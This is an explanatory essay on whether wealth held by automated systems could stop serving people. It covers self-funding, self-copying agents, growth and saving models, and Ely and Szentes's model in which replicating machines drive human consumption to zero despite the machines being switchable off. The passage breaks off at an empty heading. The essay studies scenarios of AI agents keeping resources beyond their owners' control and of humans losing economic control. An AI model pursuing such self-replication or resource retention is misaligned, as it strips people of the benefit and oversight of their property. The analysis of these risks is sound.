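# Machine ownership of assets: could wealth held by automated systems stop serving people?

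## What it would mean for a machine to own something

Under machine ownership of assets, money, companies and productive equipment would pass from people to automated systems. Programmers have asked whether software could earn enough to pay its own running costs, and lawyers have asked who owns what such software earns. Some economists argue that wealth held by machines could keep growing without ever benefiting a human. That claim is hard to judge, largely because the word "own" covers several things that usually go together but don't have to.

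### A program that pays its own bills

*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011), a short essay on the Bitcoin Wiki, describes a program that stores files for money. A customer sends enough bitcoin (a digital currency that anyone with the right secret key can spend) to cover at least 24 hours of hosting and one download. The program charges each day of storage and each byte of traffic to the customer's balance, and deletes the file if the balance stays below zero for too long. It pays for its servers with this income and uses what remains to rent space from another hosting company, where it starts a copy of itself. It can't work out how to install itself on an unfamiliar host, so it buys that knowledge from a person, who supplies the installation script and the start-up money and gets the money back with interest if the copy does well. A copy that can't break even runs out of funds, and the host then deletes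 its account and the program with it, as the Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* describes.

Maxwell was describing a thought experiment, but people have since started to build versions of it. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, has described Automaton, an open-source template for an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps without supervision) that stops if it doesn't earn enough to keep running. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that such an agent can sustain itself only if its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They interpret existing tests as showing that agents can manage this on a range of tasks. However, most of those tests set an agent one isolated job at a time, and Qu and colleagues concede that a real market is much harder.

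Suppose one agent does stay solvent, and its account holds $50,000. Who owns the money, who decides what happens to it, and who benefits from it?

### Title, control and benefit

Title is ownership as the law records it, and only a legal person can hold it. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, which includes companies but so far not software. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for AI agents, says that an agent with no legal entity behind it can't use ordinary banking or enter a binding agreement. It adds that putting the agent inside a shell company or a trust still leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. So title to the $50,000 belongs to somebody other than the program, most likely whoever launched it, or to nobody.

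Control is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset, regardless of who holds legal title. A program can have this power over bitcoin, because spending it takes a cryptographic key and no proof of identity. If only the program has the key, the legal owner may be unable to get at the money. But as Qu and colleagues point out, an agent that runs on a single host stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it has.

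Benefit is harder to define, partly because the legal vocabulary is muddled. Rules against money laundering use the term "beneficial owner", which the Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* defines as the ultimate natural person who exercises influence over a legal entity. Open Ownership's *Response to the FATF consultation on draft amendments to Recommendation 25* (2022), a submission to the intergovernmental body that sets money-laundering standards, uses a wider definition that covers people with ultimate ownership or control and people on whose behalf others act. Under both definitions, someone can qualify through control alone, without evidence that they benefit. That makes sense for an investigator looking for the criminal behind a shell company, since the person in control normally gets the money. It works badly for software, which may control an asset without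 paying anyone. For machines, it is more useful to define the beneficial owner narrowly, as the human who ultimately enjoys the income or value of an asset.

Who benefits from an automated system can depend on how its accounts are set up, even if its code and customers stay much the same. Qu and colleagues compare three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps all it earns, so the developer gets neither money nor control. In the second, all the copies pay into one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can take the profits and can also cut off the copies' funds by emptying it. In the third, each copy runs on a private balance and, once that passes some threshold, sends a fraction of the surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, which seems right because most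 people who build a money-making program want the money.

Even the agent that keeps every cent benefits the people who pay it to store their files, though they own none of its wealth. A program that sells to people serves a human purpose unless it cheats them. A human purpose here means a present or future benefit to some human: consumption, services, security, or tax revenue that governments spend on people. Wealth could serve nobody only if the customers were machines too.

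### Four arrangements

When people talk about machines owning things, they usually mean one of four combinations of title, control and benefit.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who has control | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as the tool of a human-owned firm | The firm, whose shares belong to people | Managers, who can overrule the software | Shareholders, if the firm pays out |
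| A firm with human shareholders where software makes every decision | The firm, whose shares belong to people | Software, unless shareholders can still force a change | Shareholders, if the software pays out |
| Software whose owner is lost or unknown | A missing person, or nobody | Software | Nobody, unless the software passes it on |
| Software that is itself a legal person | The software | The software | Whomever it pays, if anyone |

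Today, people ordinarily run firms and use automated systems as tools. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, notes that the investment company Vanguard uses algorithms to construct customers' portfolios. Nobody supposes that the algorithms own the shares. Assets become machine-held, in any useful sense, when an automated system decides how to use them and keeps or reinvests their income, whether or not it holds legal title.

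A firm could pass from human to machine ownership through small, sensible steps. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business, each time because doing so raises profits. Its shareholders are still the same people. Alexander then supposes that an algorithm-run investment fund owns the company, and that its batteries go only into trucks that carry raw materials. By then it is hard to find a human involved in the business, though no single step looked like handing it over to machines.

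It is easier to imagine people losing track of who owns an automated system. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments. The newsletter would keep running even if the record of who owns it disappeared. Fagan also discusses a case from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which AI agents launch further agents without any human telling them to. Cowen suggests that nobody owns the new agents, which could still take payments, cover their server fees and invest in new capabilities. He worries that people could avoid tax by programming an AI to do their bidding, renouncing ownership and continuing to enjoy its services. Fagan thinks ordinary property rules could put an owner back in place.

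No software has legal personality yet. Maxwell's essay describes a near substitute, in which the file-storage program uses web forms to order the paperwork for a company, which then holds the program's assets. The program's offspring get subsidiaries that technically belong to their users, under a charter that gives the users very little authority. On the terms above, this is a firm with human owners and software in control, even though it looks like a machine that owns itself. The difference would matter a great deal if the users went to court.

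### The claim as a chain

Christiano (2014) argued in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. People are today's most important resource, and because nobody can own or fully shape them, fortunes disperse over the generations. These limits don't apply to machines. The economist Anton Korinek later treated machines as more than equipment in economic accounts. In a January talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), he described a working economy in which machines produce solely for machines, and rejected as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. In a second talk that September, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), he used the word "absorption" for the share of output that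 a human or a machine takes to maintain, improve or multiply itself.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give the fullest recent version of this idea in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They write that AI systems may come to produce most economic value and also absorb a growing part of it for purposes "that bypass human consumption entirely". Their plain-language companion, *The future of tax policy* (2026), calls the scenario hypothetical and uses it to stress-test the tax system.

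Spelled out, the claim that machine wealth would stop serving people has five links:

1. Machines come to do most production.
2. The income therefore goes to assets instead of to workers.
3. Machines come to control or own those assets.
4. They reinvest the income and pay none of it to people.
5. So the wealth serves no human purpose.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold, and the evidence for one is mostly no evidence for the next.

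Even if machines could do nearly every job, they might not do most of them, because people may still want some things from other people. Korinek and Lockwood allow for this in a footnote. How much of production machines take over depends on what they can do, what they cost compared with a human wage, and what buyers prefer.

Whether the income then leaves workers is a matter for national accounts. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which is the part that pays for human work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. Korinek and Lockwood use a standard production function,

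Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour and A is productivity. If markets are competitive, wages come to exactly 1 − α of output and capital gets α. With α at 0.4, workers receive 60 of every 100 produced. As α approaches one, their share goes to nothing, and so does the most that a government could raise, as a share of output, by taxing wages. A small share is still not the same thing as a small wage: 5 per cent of 2,000 is more than 60 per cent of 100. And if some human task remained both scarce and necessary, its price could rise enough to keep the labour share up even with machines doing most of the work.

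Korinek and Lockwood report that the labour share has fallen in recent decades. Korinek had already listed the decline in 2018 among developments "consistent with" the rise of artificially intelligent agents. The decline supports little more than that, because it was on record years before any software could plausibly have run a company, and it doesn't show who owns the capital that gained.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy with little labour, the capital stock is defined as the sum of what individuals and the government hold. Even if α, capital's share of income, rises to one and nobody earns a living from work, all income still belongs to people or to the state. Inequality may be terrible, since some people own a lot and others nothing, but the machines own nothing either. The claim that machines could own or control wealth needs a separate argument, with evidence from property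 law, corporate governance, and experience with software that people can or can't overrule. Korinek offered large technology companies as forerunners, because they absorb great quantities of resources and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control rights. The example illustrates a loss of control better than a loss of benefit, because shareholders whose votes count for little can still sell their shares.

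Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* gives a reason to doubt that machines would keep everything, even if they had control. The earliest companies had to sell to humans, and later ones sold to companies that sold to humans. Similarly, however many funds own funds that own firms, a human put in the first money, so people should remain the shareholders of last resort. Alexander adds "(is this right?)" and suggests exceptions. A company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to get steel could accidentally end up selling only to each other. There might also be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human, each slightly off from what the layer below it needs, until the last one is doing something that no person asked for. A rich donor could also set up an automated charity with a fixed aim of its own, but its influence would be limited by its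 share of the money.

The argument about shareholders of last resort establishes who has a claim, but payment depends on whether shareholders can make the software declare a dividend. Growth models can show when the wealth of a machine that saves would outgrow that of people who spend. Old foundations and trusts show what has happened to wealth left to accumulate, and the payout records of existing funds are also relevant.

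Even if machines reinvested everything they earned, their wealth could still serve people. The machines may sell things to people cheaply or rent land from them. They may also pay tax, though this channel is limited. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood, and an AI-run company that reinvested most of its surplus would show little taxable profit. Reinvestment is also normal for a growing firm, whose owners hope to spend the money later. Assessing this link requires figures on what people consume and a value judgement about whose benefit counts.

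### Why growth figures can't settle it

Gross domestic product (GDP) cannot replace those figures. It adds up what a country produces for final use: household consumption, government purchases, investment, and exports minus imports. A new factory or data centre counts as investment because the economy produced it that year, even if no one has benefited from it yet. In Korinek's terms, people absorb consumption spending, machines absorb investment spending, and the two together make up output.

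Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade produces 100, of which people consume 80 and firms invest 20. Some years later it produces 300, but people still consume 80 and the other 220 goes into power stations, data centres and robot factories. GDP has tripled and human consumption hasn't changed. Alexander's self-absorbed economy of algorithm-run banks and robot companies is an extreme case of this, which is why he could write that it "would have all the signs of economic growth we have today".

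Dismissing the 220 because nobody consumed it would be just as wrong. A country that builds heavily for thirty years may live much better in the thirty-first, and for most of that time its accounts would look a lot like those of an economy that was never going to stop building. Telling the two apart takes many years of consumption data and some knowledge of whether anyone has the power to stop the building and spend the proceeds.

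## Growth models in which machines save and people consume

In most growth models, the only reason to build a machine is so that somebody can consume more later. The model Korinek presented in 2018 treats people and machines as the same kind of entity, and its equations don't require that a person ultimately consume what is produced.

### People and machines in the same equations

Each entity, human (h) or machine (m), supplies some work L and absorbs some output x. What it absorbs determines how its numbers N change from one period to the next:

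N_i′ = G_i(x_i) N_i.

There is a level of absorption at which numbers hold steady. Call it subsistence, s_h for a person and s_m for a machine. A person needs food and housing, while a machine needs electricity and spare parts, plus a replacement when it wears out. Output depends on both kinds of work, each scaled by its productivity A, and on a factor T that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy:

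Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T).

Humans and machines together absorb all output, so X_h + X_m = Y, where X_h is the total absorbed by humans, X_m is the total absorbed by machines, and Y is output. Korinek notes that an entity doesn't have to be conscious to absorb resources, as long as its behaviour can be described as if it were pursuing something.

Familiar models are special cases. If the human population follows a fixed path and machines wear out at a constant rate, the result is the standard textbook growth model, and adding a minimum income that people need to survive gives the Malthusian model. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, also sorted the US national accounts this way. For the second quarter of 2018, he counted consumption (68 per cent of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18 per cent) as machine absorption and government spending (17 per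 cent) as shared. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the US imports more than it exports. Korinek thinks the machine figure is much too low, since firms record most of their spending on intelligent software as a running cost rather than as investment. But it is also too high in one respect, because investment includes new houses, which people live in.

### When machines leave more for people

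Korinek's worked example treats human and machine labour as interchangeable apart from their productivity:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

Here α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. (The same letter stood for capital's share earlier.) Suppose people own everything and want to support as many people as possible. Should they build machines at all? Without machines, people live on the whole output, wages and rent together. A machine added to a fixed amount of land contributes only its marginal product, which is 1 − α times the average, and it has to cover its own upkeep out of that. So machines leave more for people only if

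(1 − α) A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h.

With α at one third, the economy can support more people with machines than without them when a machine produces more than one and a half times as much as a person per unit of upkeep. Below that threshold, every machine takes more than it adds.

People and machines can still compete for T above the threshold. Korinek describes two ends of a frontier. At one end, machines absorb only their upkeep, while people absorb what their own work adds and all the rent on T. People could own the machines in this case, or the machines could be legally free but own nothing; the arithmetic is the same. At the other end, machines collect the rent. As long as property rights hold, an economy's position between the two depends on what each side starts out with and on which is more productive or more patient. If they don't, it depends on which side can outwit or overpower the other.

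Suppose machine productivity keeps rising and human productivity doesn't. Machines multiply until the last one added only just covers its upkeep. They crowd the scarce factor T, which also lowers what an hour of human work can add. Under Korinek's "Iron Law", human wages and population then both tend to zero, with three exceptions. The law doesn't hold if people keep all the property, if the scarce factors that go into human necessities are useless to machines, or if human labour remains essential to something machines need. The first and third exceptions hold today, so the law describes a possible future economy and can't be tested on the present one.

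### An economy with no people in it

If L_h is zero and T is 1 in the example, the condition for a steady state becomes s_m L_m = (A_m L_m)^(1−α), which has a positive solution. Machines make parts and power, and other machines use them. This is the basis for Korinek's view that a machine-only economy is feasible. Something has to absorb the output, but it need not be a person for the equation to balance.

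The algebra is right, but the example adds human and machine labour together, so it assumes that machines can do whatever people do. If production needed even a little human work that nothing could replace, output would be zero when L_h is zero. The feasibility result therefore restates the first link of the chain, that machines do the producing, in its strongest form, and isn't evidence that they will.

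Capable machines would also need funding, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation can pay for itself. Before a point the paper calls breakaway, part of the investment comes from workers' savings. Automation shrinks the wages behind those savings, so a very fast rollout could undermine its own funding. After breakaway, saving out of the income from capital and "artificial labour" covers the cost of running and extending the system. In the model, a further step of automation can strengthen breakaway even if it lowers total output, because it moves income towards the part of the economy that funds the investment. Automation then no longer depends on wage earners' savings, but somebody still owns the artificial labour, and the model leaves open whether automation could also do without human shareholders.

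### Machines as foreign owners

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, represent machine owners with a variable that economists normally use for foreigners. The disposable income of a country's people is the return on the capital they own, plus their wages, income from the AI services they own, and transfers, all after tax. A fraction ζ_K of the capital belongs to outsiders, who receive the income from it. The equation for the people's income is the same whether these outsiders are pension funds abroad or autonomous AI systems in the same country.

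This equivalence is useful partly because the accounts for it already exist. Gross national income, unlike GDP, counts only what a country's residents receive, so a statistician could classify machines that own assets as non-residents and track the gap between the two measures. But the equivalence holds only from the point of view of one country's residents. Profits that go abroad still reach a person somewhere, which may not be true of profits that an AI system keeps.

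Growiec and his co-authors then ask which factor would earn the income. As long as some essential tasks need a human, human work keeps a stable share. Once AI can do all of them, physical capital, including chips and robots, becomes the scarce input, and its share of income tends to one. The shares of human work and AI software tend to zero, the latter because software can run on whatever hardware there is. Transformative AI (TAI) can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the "dual human–TAI economy", AI systems keep their own earnings but respect human property, and both sides accumulate capital. Growiec and his co-authors expect ζ_K to tend to one. The human economy continues, fairly stagnant and perhaps fairly equal, beside a booming one that people don't own. Most of the paper ranks taxes and transfers for milder scenarios.

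The paper's reason for ζ_K tending to one is that human work becomes negligible next to AI, but that isn't enough. In the same model, capital earns nearly all income, and people start out owning nearly all the capital. If people and machines reinvested the same fraction of their income at the same return, the human share of capital would stay the same, however little human work was worth. The paper leaves preferences "deliberately underspecified", so the result is expected rather than derived. For ζ_K to tend to one, machines have to save a larger fraction of their income than people do or earn a higher return on what they save.

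### The saving race in numbers

The figures here are an illustration, with inputs chosen for easy arithmetic. Machines own 1 per cent of all wealth and people own 99 per cent. Everyone earns 10 per cent a year. Machines reinvest all of it, so their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. People live on their capital income and save 60 per cent of it, so theirs grows by 6 per cent. The ratio of machine wealth to human wealth therefore grows by 4 per cent a year, and with continuous compounding it climbs from 1/99 to 1 in

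ln 99 / 0.04 ≈ 115 years.

At a return of 30 per cent the gap between the growth rates is 12 points and the same journey takes about 38 years.

| Return | Share of income people save | Years until machines own half | Yearly growth of human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 46 | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 115 | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 460 | 9% |
| 30% | 60% | 38 | 18% |

In the second row, human wealth still doubles about every twelve years. By the time machines own half of all wealth, people own and consume nearly a thousand times as much as they did at the start. The multiple is the same in the last row, but everything happens three times faster. So people don't become poor just because their share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Whether that share shrinks at all depends on the difference in saving between machines and people, and when it shrinks depends mostly on the return.

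The reassuring part of this depends on whether the 10 per cent return is measured before or after wear. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that arguments of this sort fail to separate several assumptions, including how fast equipment wears out. Suppose machines earn 10 per cent before wear and lose 5 per cent of their value to wear each year. The wealth of an owner who reinvests everything then grows by 5 per cent a year, and that of an owner who saves 60 per cent grows by 1 per cent. The gap is still four points and the crossing still comes after 115 years, but human wealth has only tripled by then. If wear were 7 per cent, people would slowly use up their capital. AI chips wear out or go out of date much faster than buildings, so this isn't a remote case.

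The illustration also leaves out differences in wealth between people. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. People who start with no wealth would gain nothing from having it grow at six per cent.

There are no data on whether machines would save everything, because no machine owns anything. Arguments that competition would favour machines that save everything are more about control than growth.

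### Why returns used to fall

There have always been big savers, but none has ended up owning everything. Trammell's explanation is that capital adds less as it accumulates, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. When the rich have built up capital, the return on it has therefore tended to fall and wages to rise. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. On that evidence, the scenario in the table has never occurred, because returns would not have stayed at 10 per cent.

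If robots can use the hammers, the correction fails, and whoever persistently saves most pulls further ahead. Trammell is writing about rich families, but the argument applies to any saver. He adds that large investors tend to earn more than small ones. The biggest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Private companies, which ordinary savers can't easily buy into, now hold 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. If machines earned 12 per cent while people earned 10 per cent and went on saving 60 per cent of their earnings, the 115 years would shrink to about 77.

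Ramsey's conjecture is an older and harsher version of the result, because people lose the capital itself, whereas people in the illustration lose only their share. As *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes it, if people differ in how patient they are, the most patient ends up with all the capital and everyone else lives on wages, which might not exist in a fully automated economy. The same paper has a model in which everyone keeps some capital. It assumes that people become more patient as their consumption rises, and that each takes account of what the others save. The first assumption seems quite likely to hold for people whose wealth has multiplied by a thousand, because they would find it hard to keep spending 40 per cent of their income. If they saved 90 per cent instead of 60, the 115 years in the illustration would become 460.

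### Saving too much

In the 1960s, economists worked out how much consumption an economy would lose by reinvesting everything. In Robert Solow's growth model, an economy saves a constant fraction s of its output, and capital builds up until saving is just enough to replace what wears out and equip new workers. If capital's share of income is one third, output at that point is proportional to the square root of s. Saving everything gives the highest output the economy can sustain, set here at 100, but leaves nothing to consume. If the economy saves half, output is 71 and consumption is 35. If it saves one third, output falls to 58 but consumption rises to 38, the highest level any saving rate can sustain.

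Edmund Phelps called this best rate the golden rule in 1961. An economy that saves more than that is over-accumulating. Its people could consume more now and in every later year by saving less. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that ordinary markets can over-accumulate if each generation saves enough for its old age. In 1972 David Cass gave a general test for over-accumulation, which is roughly whether the interest rate stays too far below the growth rate for too long.

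A quick check is to compare what the owners of capital, as a group, earn from it with what they invest. Trammell puts capital's historical share of income in rich countries at 20 to 40 per cent, while in Korinek's accounts 18 per cent of US output went into investment. So owners earned more than they invested, though only slightly more at the bottom of that range.

Phelps's result depends on returns falling as capital accumulates. If they do fall, machines that save everything are the extreme case of over-accumulation. But full automation is supposed to stop returns from falling. When capital no longer needs workers, a unit saved today keeps yielding more than a unit later, and there is no best saving rate to overshoot. Even saving 99 per cent can then leave whoever eventually consumes better off, though saving still benefits no one if nobody ever consumes.

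### Land, energy and who collects the rent

Returns can't stay constant forever if production needs some factor, T, that no one can make more of. In Korinek's example, the owners of T receive a fraction α of output however many machines there are. If α is a tenth and people keep all of T, they receive a tenth of output even after machines own every robot and data centre. Machines can't reduce this share by reinvesting in more machines. They would have to buy T, which people can refuse to sell. The human share therefore levels off at α instead of falling to zero, and the rents people receive grow with output.

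This seems to me the best of the economic replies, but its weak point is distribution, because most people own very little T. Trammell points out that a house gets most of its value from the building or from being near other people, and that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People with no land or energy to rent out pay rent but don't receive it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even as the economy produces more and more.

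Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, uses the same point against Nick Bostrom's suggestion that even a minute share of an astronomical GDP would make people rich. If the growth is mostly in virtual goods, while food still needs land that has other uses, a minute share would buy very little food. Pueyo compares this with the role of biofuels in famines. In the illustration, if the price of food and housing rose by 7 per cent a year relative to everything else, people could buy less of both each year even though their measured wealth kept doubling every twelve years.

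*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts human energy use at around 0.01 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and argues that physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. But in the illustration, total wealth has risen about 1,950-fold by the time machines hold half of it, at either return. If energy use had risen in step, the economy would be using about a fifth of that solar energy. Constant returns become hard to believe in at about this scale, at least on one planet and without large gains in efficiency. Beyond it, the advantage moves from whoever saves most to whoever holds T.

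### Cheaper goods and loans

How much people gain from buying what machines produce depends partly on what they buy. Korinek expects the goods machines use to fall in price faster than the goods people consume, because the latter contain more human labour. The gain also depends on competition. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models a single firm that is the only seller of goods and the only employer, with a fixed stock of capital and workers who own none of it. Once automation passes a threshold, a small further improvement leads the firm to replace its whole workforce, and its profit rises while total output falls. If automation keeps improving, output eventually passes its old level. Barkan presents this as a counterexample and doesn't claim that it describes a real economy, but it shows that better machines don't necessarily make goods cheaper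 when there are no rival sellers.

People can also share in the growth by lending. The illustration already includes this, since people who lend to machines at the going return earn the same 10 per cent as people who own robots. The effect on people also depends on how machines save. If a machine sells things to people and hoards the money, it has supplied real goods without yet taking any in return, but if it spends the money on farmland or power stations, it competes with people for those assets.

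### What people could sell to machines

Economists have a standard reason to expect trade between very unequal partners. Even someone who is better at everything has limited time, and gains by leaving some tasks to others. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin apply this reasoning to the common comparison of people with ants, arguing that a superintelligence would also have better uses for some of its time.

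*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy that automates all the work growth depends on and may leave some of the rest to people, because computing power has better uses. In Fortune's (2026) summary of Restrepo's view, most human work isn't important enough to replace. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income goes to zero as computing power grows.

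Two published estimates give a feel for this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites a figure of about 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses 10^23 operations per year for one human brain. Together they make all the AI chips in the world equal to about three million brains, which is tiny next to eight billion people. After a millionfold increase the chips would equal three trillion brains, and people would supply less than 0.3 per cent of the total. Each person's wage could be the same as before. (The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.)

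People may do better than that in particular jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* draws on the old observation that walking and handling objects need far more computation than algebra does. If automating physical tasks is costly enough, people can keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds the job of checking AI agents' work, since unchecked work can create legal liability, but treats much of the human advantage as provisional. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people are useful to AI systems because they can help restore them. As the systems get better at restoring themselves, the share of them worth devoting to human service falls, and past a threshold it is zero.

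None of this guarantees a wage that anyone can live on. Korinek gives the example of horses, which lived in symbiosis with people for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms. A horse could still pull a cart, and trade theory correctly implies that there was some task at which it was least bad. But its work no longer covered the cost of its feed, which in the model means that what an hour of work adds had fallen below s_h, and the number of horses collapsed.

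Unlike horses, people can own assets, so they could live on rents and dividends long after their work had stopped paying for their food. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that once machines can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses the leverage it gets from trade. Machine-run companies would then need some reason to look after people other than what people produce. Property rights are one such reason, but only as long as someone enforces them.

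## Arguments that people could keep title and lose control

Shareholders lost day-to-day control of large companies long before software could run one. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means wrote that shares in the biggest American companies had spread among so many people that nobody held enough to control them. The largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1 per cent of it. By their count, managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest companies outside finance, often while owning very little of them.

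Shareholders still have ways to restrain managers. They elect directors, who can dismiss a manager. Courts can make managers repay money they took for themselves, although judges rarely overrule an honest business decision. If managers run a company badly, its shares become cheap, and an outsider can buy enough of them to replace the managers. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen described a case similar to the worry about machines. He argued that American oil companies had kept drilling after exploration became unprofitable because managers preferred spending cash to handing it to shareholders, and that it took takeover bids to make them pay it out.

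These checks would work differently on software. A manager may behave well for fear of losing a salary and a reputation. A program may have neither, so dismissing it helps only if the replacement is better. Takeovers have the same weakness, because a buyer gains nothing by replacing a program with another copy of it. A court can order a company to pay its shareholders, but somebody needs access to the accounts to carry out the order. On the other hand, owners can test a program on thousands of invented situations before they appoint it, which they couldn't do with a chief executive. It is still hard to know what the program would do in a situation nobody tested. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the designer of an AI agent to an employer writing a contract. Neither can cover every case, so the designer can't be sure what the agent is optimising, even when it is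 clearly optimising something.

People can hand over decisions without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, shareholders who never vote still have control, provided a vote would work if they held one.

### Machines that make more machines

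Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how people could be left with nothing to consume without anyone taking their property, even if the machines have no goals and little intelligence. Their model economy has hardware, a fixed supply of electricity and a single consumer good, and people own all the firms and electricity. Each firm runs one machine, made up of a unit of hardware and the software on it. The firm chooses how much electricity to feed the machine, and the software determines how the output is used. A machine of type h turns its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into the consumer good. It copies its code onto every machine it makes. Firms can't rewrite the code, but they can always cut the power, which Ely and Szentes describe as apparently a best case for humans.

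Suppose that H machines and E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, and that there are 100 units of electricity. (This formula is a little simpler than the paper's technical conditions allow, but it makes the arithmetic easy.) With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of that replaces worn-out machines and people consume the other half, which is the most they can get. With 300 machines, output is 50 per cent higher, at 300, but all of it goes into replacing machines, so people consume nothing.

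In the good case, every machine has h = 1, so it makes one replacement for itself and then one unit of consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a machine with h = 1.01. Its line grows by 1 per cent a round, while the others only replace themselves. The firm that owns it may not mind, because the firm's revenue is the same if a new machine sells for as much as a unit of consumer goods.

Whether the line spreads depends on how well buyers understand the machines' code. If they understand it perfectly, machines that overproduce copies can sell for nothing. A firm that owned one would have to power it while it made 1.01 worthless copies before it made any consumer goods, and the 0.99 units of goods that followed wouldn't cover the electricity bill of 1. So the firm leaves it switched off, and the line dies out. Even with perfect understanding, this works only if prices make overproduction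 unprofitable. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices exist and are consistent with a competitive market, but not that a market would settle on them.

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same power and any type with h above 1 can spread. An equilibrium is stable if a few altered machines can't spread in it, and the only stable one in this case is where machines make only more machines. People still own every firm and all the electricity, and they can still shut the machines off, but their property earns them nothing because machines and electricity both have a price of zero. No single firm can avoid this, because every machine on sale has the same fault.

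The main theorem covers everything in between. Buyers see a reading of how many new machines a firm's machine made, which equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. An efficient machine could produce any reading up to 1 + a, so buyers treat all of those alike. Suppose they scrap every new machine that comes with a higher reading. A machine of type h then leaves, on average,

h × G(1 + a − h)

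surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. At h = 1 this is exactly 1. When h rises slightly, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the risk of detection rises much more slowly, because errors near the limit are very rare. Some type just above 1 therefore always spreads, however small a is. Ely and Szentes conclude that without perfect transparency, the unique stable equilibrium has zero human consumption.

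Suppose the measurement error follows a triangular distribution from -0.1 to 0.1, centred on zero. A machine that overproduces by 10 per cent is detected half the time, so its line soon vanishes. One that overproduces by 1 per cent is detected only 0.5 per cent of the time, and its line grows by about 0.5 per cent a round, or tenfold in about 470 rounds. If measurement becomes ten times as precise, the fastest-growing type overproduces by only 0.01 per cent and needs about 46,000 rounds to grow tenfold. The theorem covers both cases equally, but they are very different problems. Tenfold growth in the faster case takes about 1,400 years if a round is the three-year life of a chip, and about nine years if it is a weekly software update.

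The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error within the range were equally likely, buyers would detect the machine that overproduces by 1 per cent 5 per cent of the time, and scrapping would eliminate its line. The result depends too on buyers in the model judging each machine by a single reading. Because overproduction passes from one machine to the next, a buyer who averaged the readings of a thousand machines from the same line would easily detect overproduction of 1 per cent.

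Ely and Szentes prove that, in their model economy, owning everything and being able to switch it off doesn't guarantee control. They show that no level of consumption above zero is stable, but they don't trace a path from a few faulty machines to zero consumption. The model also has no regulator, and nobody in it can write new software when the old software goes wrong.

Hadfield and Koh describe a related problem with AI agents that shop for people. Such agents will sometimes misjudge what their owners want. Prices still reflect human preferences if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents share a bias, or somebody manipulates them, prices no longer reflect those preferences, and firms that follow prices make the wrong things.

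### Who does the selecting?

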